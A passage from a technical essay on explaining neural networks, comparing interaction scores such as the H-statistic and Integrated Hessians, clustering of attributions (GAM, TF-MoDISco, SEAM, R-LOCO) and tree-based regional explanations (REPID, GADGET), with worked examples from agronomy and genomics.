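A harder limit is that these backgrounds must treat the positions as independent. A biologist can make cysteine common at one position and alanine common at another, but can't specify that the two tend to occur together, as amino acids in natural proteins often do. Similarly, the agronomist could choose how wet and how fertile the plots are, but couldn't specify that the wet plots are usually the fertile ones.

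## Can interaction scores stand in for the local effects?

Averages of local effects mislead mainly because of interactions, so some researchers list which variables interact and how strongly. In the formula where the slope in x₁ was 3 or −3 depending on x₃, the average curve for x₁ was flat, but a list of interactions would have x₁ and x₃ at the top.

### The H-statistic

The definition of an interaction given earlier, a squared mixed derivative that is positive on average, comes from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). To measure the strength of an interaction, they use partial dependence, which requires no derivatives and so works for any model. If two variables don't interact, the partial dependence surface for the pair is just the sum of their two separate curves. The H-statistic measures how far the surface departs from that sum:

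H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

Here Fⱼₖ is the surface, and Fⱼ and Fₖ are the curves. All three are shifted to average zero, and the sums run over the data points. H² is the share of the surface's variance that the two curves don't explain. It is 0.9 for x₁ and x₃ in the sign-changing formula. For the yield function w + n + 2wn, H² is 4/6, or 0.67, on a farm where water and nitrogen are unrelated and average 0. It drops to 4/14, or 0.29, on a farm where nitrogen averages 1 instead, because water's main effect is larger there. The mixed derivative is 2 on both farms, but H² differs because it depends on the background distribution, as an average effect does.

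The denominator causes a more practical problem. Suppose the yield model also contained the term 0.01ab, where a and b are two otherwise irrelevant soil measurements. It would add almost nothing to the variance of the predictions, but H² for a and b would be 1, because their surface contains only the interaction. This problem appeared in two tests on a standard simulated formula in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the H-statistic failed to identify the true pair in a boosted trees model and ranked two pairs of irrelevant variables highest. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), it identified the true pair but also indicated many strong interactions among irrelevant variables. Leaving out the denominator removed most of these. Friedman and Popescu had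 suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model instead when only influential interactions matter.

Correlated inputs can also inflate H². For the function x₁² − x₁x₂ with normally distributed inputs, H² is 0.33 if the inputs are independent and 8.6 if their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation the two terms nearly cancel, so the function varies much less than its interaction does. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that the statistic can exceed 1 and notes that there are no guidelines for what counts as a strong interaction.

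Correlated inputs can also cause the model itself to learn false interactions. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal too, so a model may learn an interaction when the real process depends only on x₁². Friedman and Popescu warn that this can happen even in a highly accurate model.

They also propose a test for whether an apparent interaction could have arisen by chance. The scientist fits an additive model, shuffles its errors among the data points, and adds them back to its predictions to create artificial outcomes without interactions. She repeats this many times and retrains the full model, such as a neural network, on each artificial dataset to see how large H gets by chance.

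Even a large and significant H doesn't show where in the input space an interaction is strong or what shape it has, a limitation of such scores that *VINE* (2019) points out.

### From one input to many

Neural networks have slopes, so one can also measure an interaction at each input and then summarise the results. Janizek and colleagues' method, Integrated Hessians, does the first part. It builds on Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x and averages the slope along the way:

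φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

This attribution is itself a function of the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method to it again. The result shows how much xⱼ contributed to the attribution of xᵢ. For two different variables, it is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

ReLU networks have no second derivatives to integrate, so the researchers first smooth them with SoftPlus, as described earlier.

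For the plot with w = 1 and n = −0.7, and the average plot as the baseline, the method gives these values:

| | Water | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Nitrogen | −0.35 | −1.05 |

The four values add up to the prediction of −1.1, as the method guarantees. The interaction term 2wn is −1.4 on this plot, but only half of it appears in the two interaction cells. The other half is in the diagonal cells, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects. Water's diagonal cell is therefore 0.65, although its main effect is 1. The scores can help to rank interactions, but they don't separate them cleanly from main effects.

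The main test used simulated data with 10 variables and an outcome that was the sum of 20 pairwise interactions. The researchers removed the interactions each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how quickly its error rose. They tried five kinds of interaction, including products and maximums. Integrated Hessians beat the heuristic methods on every kind and did as well as two methods based on Shapley values, which are much slower. The researchers estimated that a Shapley method would have taken 1,000 hours with 500 variables.

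Lerman and colleagues then compute a global score from the mixed derivative at only four data points: those closest to the mean, the minimum and the mode of the data, and one chosen at random. In regression problems, they square the derivatives to measure an interaction's strength regardless of its direction. They chose this combination by trying many alternatives on separate simulated datasets.

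On ten test functions, the interaction scores averaged 0.975 for ranking pairs, where 1 means that every true interaction ranks above every false one and 0.5 is chance. An earlier method that infers interactions from a network's first-layer weights averaged 0.92. For groups of three variables, the interaction scores got 0.76 and the earlier method got 0.08. For groups of four, the results were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.75. The results for groups of three and four cover only candidates that at least one of the two methods proposed, so they don't show how many interactions both missed.

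Four random points can also miss an interaction that occurs in only part of the input space. If it is present for a tenth of inputs, they will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

### When the interaction itself varies

An interaction score is also an average, so it has the same weakness as an average effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and have mean zero, and x₃ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

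| Function | Mean x₁–x₂ interaction | Mean square | H² for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −x₁x₂ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0/0 |

As in the earlier example with water, nitrogen and temperature, the local effects in the last function cancel to a mean of zero, and their mean square loses the sign. The H-statistic is undefined for this function because its partial dependence surface is flat.

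Reporting both the mean and the mean square would distinguish the three functions, but identifying x₃ would still require examining groups of three variables. With 64 variables, as in the genetics simulation, there are 2,016 pairs, 41,664 triples and 635,376 groups of four. Lerman and colleagues shorten the search by keeping only the ten strongest groups of each size and building larger groups from them. They can do this because, by the derivative definition, three variables can interact only if every pair of them does. Friedman and Popescu's search starts by testing whether each variable interacts with any of the others. This test would flag all three variables in x₁x₂x₃, but the next step, which uses the pairwise H to look for each variable's partners, would find none.

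Interactions also vary in real data. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The network learned that venetoclax and artemisinin work less well together than their separate effects would suggest, and outside data confirmed this. But the strength of the interaction differed between patients, which a single score for the two drugs would hide. The interaction tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes.

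Some interactions have the same sign wherever they occur. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) call these context-free in *Can I Trust You More?*. Their example is "not" and "bad", which together almost always make a sentence more positive. The whole sentence can still be negative, as in "the film is really not so much bad as bland".

To test for such interactions, they create thousands of variations of one input, train a small network to imitate the original model on them, and look for interactions in the small network. They then check whether each interaction has the same sign for other inputs. To rule out coincidence, they also retrain the original model to reverse the interaction at a single input and see whether it reverses at other inputs.

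Researchers studied the word "cet", a form of "this" or "that" used before a vowel, in a model that translates English into French. Eight English word pairs, such as "this" and "event", favoured "cet" in all 209 cases where the method detected an interaction. After the researchers reversed each interaction in one sentence, they found it reversed in at least 93% of the cases they then detected. In a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds to DNA, an interaction among the six letters CACGTG increased the predicted binding all 94 times the method detected it.

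For interactions like these, a signed global score fairly summarizes the direction. It may not fairly summarize the size, which Tsang and colleagues didn't require to be constant. They also counted only cases where their method detected the interaction, and they acknowledge that the detection may be wrong. A consistent interaction also doesn't have to be sensible. Their sentiment model, for example, treated "too" and "bad" as a positive combination.

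### Interactions and contributions

Even a perfectly stable interaction score doesn't measure the variables' joint effect on the output. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 3 on their own, and together they lower it by 4. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, although the two words make the sentence much more negative. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, consider such scores misleading as explanations of a prediction. They would use the interaction only to decide which words belong together, and then report the joint contribution of those words, here −4. Janizek and colleagues reply that both the interaction and the joint contribution can be of interest, depending on the application.

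Attribution methods divide interactions among the individual variables instead of listing them. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that the attributions from 14 methods can all be written as weighted sums of single-variable effects and group effects, with weights that differ between methods. The Shapley value splits a group's effect equally among its members. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, divides a term in proportion to its exponents, so x₁ gets two-thirds of x₁²x₂ and x₂ gets one-third.

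Their example is a network that recognises study rooms:

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

Each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. When the book, desk and lamp are all present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. A method that removes one object at a time gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These add up to 9 because the method counts the whole interaction once for each object in it.

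The Shapley values add up correctly, but a network with no interactions could produce the same ones:

g = 3⅔ × book + ⅔ × desk + ⅔ × lamp

For a picture with all three objects, f and g have the same output and the same Shapley values. But removing the lamp lowers f by 2 and g by only ⅔. Removing the desk as well has no further effect on f but lowers g by another ⅔. Someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell which of these would happen.

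Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution: a variable keeps all of its own effect, only the variables in an interaction share its effect, and the shares add up to the whole. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these principles, but they divide x₁²x₂ differently. The division is therefore partly a convention, so a scientist who wants to understand the mechanism needs the interactions before they are divided.

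### How many interactions does a network use?

A list of interactions could still replace the local effects if it were short and the same for all inputs. The latest evidence suggests that the list is often short for a single input. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested image classifiers, language models and a three-dimensional shape classifier. For each input, they chose nine or ten variables, such as patches of an image or words in a prompt. They then ran the network with every possible subset of these variables masked, which gives 1,024 versions of the input for ten variables.

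They described the outputs as a sum of AND terms, which count only if every variable in a group is visible, and OR terms, which count if at least one is. Of up to 2,048 possible terms, an average of 10 to 79 had a noticeable effect on an input, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all the masked versions with an R² of 0.997.

Other experiments give similar numbers. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 22 noticeable interactions per image of a handwritten digit and 46 per small photograph. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models usually have 50 to 150 per prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to match a language model's outputs closely.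 Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of the first three papers, so these results are less independent than they may seem.

The lists are short partly because the fitting procedure minimizes the total effect while still matching the outputs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) explains that the variables not chosen stay unmasked, so the terms describe only how the chosen variables work together in that input. The 1,024 versions are all masked copies of one input, which may be quite unlike the other inputs a scientist cares about.

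Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the number of terms for networks whose average output rises smoothly as more variables become visible. They argue that most trained networks behave this way. But *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes tasks that need many terms, such as deciding whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even. With ten binary digits and an output of 1 for odd and −1 for even, all 1,024 possible AND terms are nonzero. If the digits are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the same function is a single product of ten variables, apart from its sign. The number of interactions can therefore depend on the reference point, as it did for proteins.

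A global explanation also requires the same interactions to recur across inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 photographs of faces with glasses, each divided by hand into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye. A list of the 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the noticeable ones in an average photograph. The equivalent list for 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes covered 69%. The conditions favoured high coverage, because the inputs in each set belonged to one category and had matching parts, and 100 is already about a tenth of the possible interactions. The test also ignored signs, so an interaction that raised the output for one face and lowered it for another counted as shared, although the two effects would cancel in an average.

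Language models vary more in how much their interactions overlap. Lou and colleagues compared the interactions that two models use for the same prompt and found that shared interactions dominated for some prompts and unshared ones for others. The shared interactions tended to involve fewer words and to cancel each other less.

Interactions among many variables are also less likely to reappear when the training data change. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers of the same design, each on a separate half of a dataset. More than 70% of the total effect of single variables in one network also appeared in the other, but only about a third of the total effect of groups of six did. A scientist who finds a six-way interaction in one trained network should therefore check whether it appears in a second network before trying to explain it.

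## Does grouping inputs with similar explanations help?

Grouping shows which inputs the network treats alike, which a list of interactions doesn't. A scientist sorts the inputs into groups with similar local explanations and averages the explanations within each group. In the earlier formula, the slope in x₁ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of x₃, and the slope in x₃ is 1 for every input, so two groups describe the whole model apart from the jump at x₃ = 0.

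Sometimes the scientist already has groups, such as cell types. Otherwise, a clustering algorithm can search for them among the explanations.

### Averaging by known labels

Biologists often use UMAP to draw each cell as a dot on a flat map, with cells that have similar gene activity close together. The map doesn't show which genes determine a cell's position. Arcadia Science's *From black box to glass box* (2025) trained a network to compute the map positions of human bone marrow cells of 12 types. It then used equivalent linear mapping, the method from its genetics experiment, to divide each cell's position into contributions from individual genes. It averaged the sizes of these contributions within each cell type, using 16 networks with different random starting weights.

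At least one of these averages combines two patterns. Normoblasts, which are immature red blood cells, occupy two regions on the map. The gene HBD contributes most in one and HBB in the other, and the HBD region extends into the neighbouring erythroblasts. The boundaries between explanations therefore don't match the boundaries between cell types, and a biologist who saw only the average for normoblasts would miss this.

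The contributions add up almost exactly to each cell's position on the map. But the method freezes this network's normalisation layers separately for each cell, much as Golden did with language models, so the contributions are not local effects and don't predict how a cell would move if its genes became more active. For example, doubling all of the network's inputs would not move the cell.

### Clustering attributions

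Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed an early method for finding groups without labels, called Global Attribution Mapping (GAM). It has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every variable in every prediction, using any local method.
2. Drop the signs and divide by the total, so that each prediction's attributions become shares that add up to 1.
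3. Measure how differently each pair of predictions ranks the variables. One option, the weighted Kendall distance, adds a penalty for every two variables that the predictions rank in opposite orders. The penalty is the product of the two variables' shares in both predictions.
4. Choose K predictions as centres and assign every other prediction to the nearest one. Move each centre to the member with the smallest total distance to the rest of its cluster, and repeat.
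5. Report each centre's shares as the explanation for its cluster, along with the number of inputs in the cluster.

The scientist chooses K, the number of clusters. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the value that gives the highest silhouette score, which compares similarity within clusters to similarity between them.

One test of GAM used simulated data with two variables, A and B, and two classes. Only A predicted the class for half of the inputs, and only B did for the other half. A small network trained on this data reached 99% accuracy. Its attributions came from LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's predictions on random variations of one input. GAM found one cluster of 953 inputs in which A had a 0.93 share of the attribution, and another of 1,047 in which B had a 0.95 share. When A was the predictive variable for 75% of inputs, the corresponding cluster contained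 72% of all inputs.

This was an easy test. Both variables were between 0 and 2 in one group and between 3 and 5 in the other, so a plot of the data would have revealed the groups without any explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues also report only the sizes of the clusters, not whether each input ended up in the right one.

The distance measure can rate opposite explanations as closer than similar ones. Two predictions with shares of (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) have opposite explanations, but the Kendall distance between them is only 0.003. Shares of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) give almost the same explanation, but their distance is 0.062, about 20 times as large. If both predictions rank the variables in the same order, the distance is zero whatever the shares. With two variables, the measure therefore separates inputs mainly by which variable has the larger share. The test couldn't reveal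 this flaw because that happened to be the right criterion in the simulation.

Dropping the signs is a more serious problem for effects that depend on location. In the sign-changing formula, slopes of (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both become shares of (0.75, 0.25), so GAM would put all the inputs in one group.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Clustering can also reveal rare patterns that are lost in an average. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. They used spectral relevance analysis, which computes a map of the important pixels in each image and clusters the maps so that a person can inspect each cluster. In one cluster, the important pixels were in a corner of the image, on a tag that named the photograph's source.

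About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this tag. In an average over all horse pictures, the tag would have been a faint patch beside a blurred horse. The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported a horse. (The classifier was an older kind of model, not a neural network, but the method applies to both.)

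### Attribution maps of DNA

Researchers in regulatory genomics now routinely cluster explanations. They train networks to predict the activity of a stretch of DNA from its sequence of letters. Much of this activity depends on motifs, short patterns where proteins called transcription factors bind. An attribution map gives each letter in a sequence a score, and motifs appear as runs of high scores. A motif can occur anywhere in a sequence, so averaging the maps position by position would blur it.

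*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that solves this by cutting the maps into short segments. The method slides a window along each map and keeps the segments whose total score stands out from noise. If the network predicts several outputs, it first sorts the segments by which outputs they raise or lower. It then clusters similar segments and derives one motif from each cluster.

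Shrikumar and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered. They first used correlation, and illustrate the problem with these three score tracks:

| Track | Scores |
|---|---|
| First | −1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1 |
| Second | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Third | −1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1 |

The second track matches the first at only one position, and the third matches it at six. But the second track has a higher correlation with the first (0.98) than the third does (0.87), because multiplying scores gives large values extra weight. They switched to continuous Jaccard similarity, which divides the overlap between two tracks by their combined size. It gives 0.36 for the second track and 0.64 for the third, so the third now ranks as more similar to the first.

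Cutting up the maps discards information about how motifs work together. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues introduced a newer method, SEAM, in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*. It keeps each map whole by studying one sequence at a time. SEAM usually generates 100,000 variants of a natural sequence by mutating each letter with a probability of 10%. It computes an attribution map for every variant, clusters the maps, and averages them within each cluster. The letters still line up across variants, so the averages are meaningful.

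SEAM then finds what the sequences in each cluster have in common. If every sequence has the original letter at a position, the pattern in that cluster probably requires it. If much more than 10% of the sequences have a mutation at a position, those mutations probably destroyed a binding site there. If every sequence has the same new letter at a position, that mutation may have created a site.

In a network trained on fruit fly DNA, one mutation turned a site for an activating protein into a site for a repressor, and the predicted activity fell sharply. Only about 3% of variants would carry any given mutation, so an average over all variants would barely show its effect.

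Seitz and colleagues used SEAM to find a pair of mutations in a human promoter (a stretch of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) that together reversed the predicted direction of copying. When they ran the network on each mutation alone, neither had much effect. This check is stronger evidence of an interaction than the clusters are, because it uses the network's predictions directly. It is still evidence only about the network, since nobody made these mutations in a cell.

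SEAM can find only patterns that occur often enough in its library. With 100,000 variants and a 10% mutation rate, a specific mutation appears in about 3,300 variants, a specific pair in about 110 and a specific triple in about four. A mechanism that requires three exact mutations is therefore unlikely to form a cluster. The results also apply only to sequences similar to the chosen one, so SEAM provides a detailed regional explanation rather than a global one.

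### Regional importance

Amoukou and Brunel want regional averages to replace local attributions altogether. Their simplest example against Shapley values is the switching model from earlier, which has six independent variables, each evenly spread between −1 and 1:

f = x₁ + x₂, if x₆ is zero or negative
f = x₃ + x₄, otherwise

When x₆ is negative, changing x₃ slightly has no effect. But the Shapley value of x₃ is x₃/4, because the calculation includes cases in which x₆ is unknown and x₃ might matter. The Shapley value of x₁, the active variable, is ¾x₁. If x₁ = 0.3 and x₃ = 1, the inactive x₃ gets slightly more credit than x₁, 0.25 compared with 0.225. LIME can make a similar error if its random variations of the input include positive values of x₆.

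Whether this is a defect depends on the question. A Shapley value compares a prediction with the average prediction, which x₃ affects. A variable that the model never uses still gets zero. But a scientist who wants to know which variables matter for this input would get the wrong answer.

Their alternative, R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), measures how much each variable improves the prediction for each input by comparing the errors of a model with the variable and one without it. Each input gets a list of improvements, one per variable. The method clusters these lists and reports the average improvement in each cluster.

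Amoukou and Brunel tested it on the formula above and on two harder ones, one with curved terms and one with products of variables. They checked how many of the variables that were active at each input a method ranked at the top, leaving out the variables that switch between formulas:

| Method | Linear terms | Curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
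| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global ranking for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

Clustering by importance worked better than clustering the inputs themselves, most clearly on the first two formulas. The inputs contain variables unrelated to the switch, and their variation makes the groups harder to find.

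The table probably exaggerates the weakness of Shapley values. Their reported score on the linear formula is 41%, barely above the 40% expected from random guessing. The exact values, ¾x₁ and x₃/4, would score about 80%, because they fail only when an active variable is close to its average of zero. Something other than the theoretical flaw, such as the way the experiment estimated or scored the values, must explain the gap between 41% and 80%. R-LOCO would still do better, at 97%, but by a much smaller margin.

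They also tested boosted decision trees on two real datasets, on diabetes and Californian housing. For each method, they set the highest-ranked variables to zero and measured how much the predictions got worse. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data and on the top three variables in the housing data. Clustering Shapley values did no better than using them individually.

R-LOCO measures how much a variable improves the prediction, not the direction of its effect. An agronomist would learn that water matters on a group of plots, but not whether to add more. Ignoring direction can also prevent the method from finding the groups. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function that equals x₂ when x₁ ≥ 0 and −x₂ otherwise. Each variable reduces the squared error by x₂² in both halves, so the method can't distinguish them.

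They suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each list and say that this separates the halves. It doesn't if x₂ takes both signs, which their calculation assumes. For example, an input with x₂ = 0.5 in one half and an input with x₂ = −0.5 in the other both have an output of 0.5, so their lists are still identical. The slope with respect to x₂ does separate the halves, since it is 1 in one and −1 in the other.

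### Whether the clusters are real

A clustering algorithm will usually divide the data even when there are no natural groups. In the yield function, the slope with respect to water is 1 + 2n, which changes smoothly with nitrogen. If the agronomist asks for two clusters of slopes, she gets a group of nitrogen-poor plots with an average slope of −0.6 and a group of nitrogen-rich plots with an average of 2.6. The standard deviation of the slopes is 1.2 within each group, compared with 2 over all plots. Four clusters would reduce it to about 0.7. Adding clusters makes the summary more accurate, but the boundaries are arbitrary, because plots on either side of one have nearly the same slope. She couldn't use the silhouette score to check whether the plots form a single group, since it is defined only for two or more clusters.

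*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) measured this problem in a related setting by clustering the attributions of many models instead of many inputs. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, their procedure still found an average of two clusters. A scientist claiming that a network uses two distinct mechanisms should therefore run the same comparison with shuffled data.

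The number of clusters matters less if the goal is only to get accurate averages. Amoukou and Brunel tried 2, 4, 8 and 20 clusters on their linear formula, and the score stayed between 96% and 98%. Splitting a true group in two does little harm as long as both parts contain enough inputs, but merging two true groups brings back the original problem of averaging. Seitz and colleagues also report that their findings held when they changed the number of clusters, the clustering algorithm or the attribution method.

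Errors in the attributions are harder to deal with. When Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their balanced simulation with Integrated Gradients instead of LIME, the clusters contained 610 and 1,390 inputs, although the true groups were equal. They found that the sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline, and their data had no natural one. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) similarly found that, for networks trained on gene activity, biological conclusions depended on suitable baselines and controls.

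A network can also predict well but have unreliable slopes. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain that a network may fit noise that barely affects its predictions but makes its output uneven from one sequence to the next. Averaging the maps within a cluster removes some of this noise, but not errors that all the maps share. For example, SEAM's maps assign each letter a separate score, which Seitz and colleagues acknowledge can hide interactions among several letters.

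Even a real and accurate cluster is of limited use if nobody can say which inputs belong to it. For each cluster, GAM gives a set of shares and a list of members, but no way for the agronomist to recognise a plot of that kind. SEAM avoids this problem because its clusters come with the mutations that define them. In their linear example, Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the inputs, to predict each input's cluster. For R-LOCO's clusters, the first question was whether x₆ was positive, which is the true rule. For clusters of the inputs themselves, the tree started with variables unrelated to that rule.

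## Can simple rules divide the input space into regions with stable effects?

After an algorithm has clustered the explanations, a decision tree can describe which inputs belong to each cluster. An algorithm can also build the tree without clusters, choosing each rule to make the effects within each branch more alike. The result is a regional explanation, in which each region has one curve and a rule, such as "nitrogen above 0.5", that the agronomist can use to see which plots the curve covers.

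Herbinger and colleagues took this approach in REPID, which finds regions for one input variable at a time. They did so partly because clustering ICE curves first can produce poor groups. In their example, an older method found five clusters and merged those with similar rules, but two of the three resulting groups mixed curves of different shapes. Herbinger and colleagues later generalised REPID to GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several variables at once. Besides ICE curves, GADGET can use Shapley values or the slopes used to compute ALE curves.

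### Measuring how much the curves differ

Both methods compare possible rules by measuring how much the curves in a region differ. They first centre each curve by subtracting its average, because ICE curves can differ in height without any interaction.

In the yield function w + n + 2wn, where water averages 0, a plot's centred curve is (1 + 2n)w. The average of these curves is w, so each plot differs from the average by 2nw, which is the interaction effect.

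REPID squares such differences and adds them up:

heterogeneity = Σₖ Σᵢ [cᵢ(xₖ) − c̄(xₖ)]²

Here cᵢ is the centred curve of input i, and c̄ is the average centred curve in the region. The sums run over a grid of values xₖ and all inputs in the region. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this number depends only on interactions that involve the chosen variable. The same holds for slopes without centring, because shifting a curve up or down doesn't change its slope.

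### Searching for a split

The search works like the training of an ordinary decision tree:

1. For every candidate variable and threshold, divide the inputs into those at or below the threshold and those above it.
2. Calculate the heterogeneity on each side and add the two numbers. If there are several variables of interest, add up their totals.
3. Keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Repeat the search inside each new region until a stopping rule applies.

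Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to the network they trained on the sign-changing formula, where the slope in x₁ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of x₃. GADGET made one split, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in x₁ and 99% of the total for all three variables. The regional curves for x₁ had slopes of −2.90 and 2.93, and those for x₃ had slopes of 1.05 and 1.07, compared with a true slope of 1.

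The splits also show which interactions are strongest. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, the slope of x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on whether x₁ is positive and whether x₃ is 0. They trained a random forest on 500 examples. REPID first split on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity, and then split both halves on x₁, which removed another 14%. REPID ranked the two interactions correctly, since in the formula that generated the data, x₃ accounts for 80% of the variance in the slope and x₁ for 20%.

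Whether such weaker interactions appear depends on the stopping rule. Herbinger and colleagues limit tree depth and region size, and also require each split to remove at least a fraction γ of what the previous split removed. They mostly set γ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their experiments. In the example, the two later splits removed 7.4% and 6.6%, each less than a tenth of the 83.5% removed by the first. With γ = 0.1, the search would have stopped after one split, and the reader would not have learned about x₁.

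### What the theorem guarantees

Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET can reduce the heterogeneity to zero in every region after enough splits, provided the candidates for splitting include every variable that interacts with the variables of interest. In each region, the joint effect of the variables of interest is then a sum of separate curves, one per variable. If the agronomist left nitrogen off the list of candidates, the search could not fully stabilise the effect of water unless other variables determined the nitrogen level.

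The theorem sets no limit on the number of splits. In a finite dataset, the differences between the curves and their regional average can always be reduced to zero by splitting until each region contains a single input, but the result would just be a list of local explanations. Whether a readable number of regions is enough depends on the model, and Herbinger and colleagues say that one rarely wants to run the search to the end.

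### Correlated inputs and longer chains of rules

Herbinger and colleagues repeated the sign-changing experiment 30 times at each of several correlations between x₁ and x₃. With correlations up to 0.7, every version of GADGET always split on x₃ first. At 0.9, with a neural network, the version based on slopes still did so in every run, but the Shapley version did so in 97% of runs and the ICE version in only 70%. ICE curves extend into combinations of x₁ and x₃ that are absent from the training data, where the network's predictions can be erratic. The network's test error was lowest at this correlation, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

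Another simulation had five inputs and five different slopes for x₁. The slope depended first on x₃, then on x₄ or x₅, and in one branch also on x₂. With boosted trees as the model, the ICE version found a median of five regions, the correct number. The version based on slopes found seven. The Shapley version found five if it recalculated the values inside each new region, but only two if it didn't.

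Shapley values must be recalculated within a region to reflect how fixing a feature there changes the interactions. The Shapley value of x₁ includes a third of a three-way interaction between x₁, x₃ and another feature. Once x₃ is fixed within a region, that becomes a two-way interaction, and the recalculated value of x₁ includes half of it.

### Smooth interactions need many regions

All of these effects change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose instead that the slope of x₁ equals x₂, and that x₂ is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The variance of an evenly spread variable is the square of its range divided by 12, so the slope has a variance of 2²/12 = 1/3. If the rules divide x₂ into k equal ranges, each has a width of 2/k, and the variance within it is

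(2/k)² / 12 = 1/(3k²)

The regions therefore leave 1/k² of the original variance:

| Number of regions | Variance left | Standard deviation of the slope within a region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.07 |

For a variable that follows a bell curve, such as nitrogen in the yield function, even the four best-placed ranges leave 12%.

Four regions may be acceptable, but the number needed multiplies when several variables affect the same slope. Suppose the slope of x₁ is x₂ + x₃ + x₄, with all three independent and evenly spread. Dividing only x₂ into four ranges leaves 69% of the slope's variance. Dividing each of the three variables in half leaves 25% and takes eight regions. Dividing each into four ranges leaves 6% but takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 regions. A dataset of 1,000 inputs would then have about 16 in each region, fewer than the minimum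 of 40 that Herbinger and colleagues set in their simulations. Three mixed derivatives, each equal to 1, would describe the same slope exactly.

Sometimes dividing a different variable requires fewer regions. If the full formula is x₁(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), we can divide x₁ into four ranges instead. Within each range x₁ is nearly constant, so the formula is close to a sum of separate effects of x₂, x₃ and x₄. These four regions leave only 6% of the variance in the output unexplained. But the slope of x₁ varies as much as before in every region, so they would help approximate the predictions but not show the effect of changing x₁.

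The ICE version of GADGET doesn't distinguish these two goals. When it splits on x₁, the curves for x₁ become shorter, with less room to diverge, so the heterogeneity falls even if the slopes are no more alike. This may explain a result in another simulation, where the only interaction was −2x₁x₂. The ICE version split mostly on x₁ and used a median of four regions, while the version based on slopes split on the two variables more equally and used seven. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that correlated inputs might be responsible, but the shortened curves would produce the same pattern.

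### Interactions that appear only after two splits

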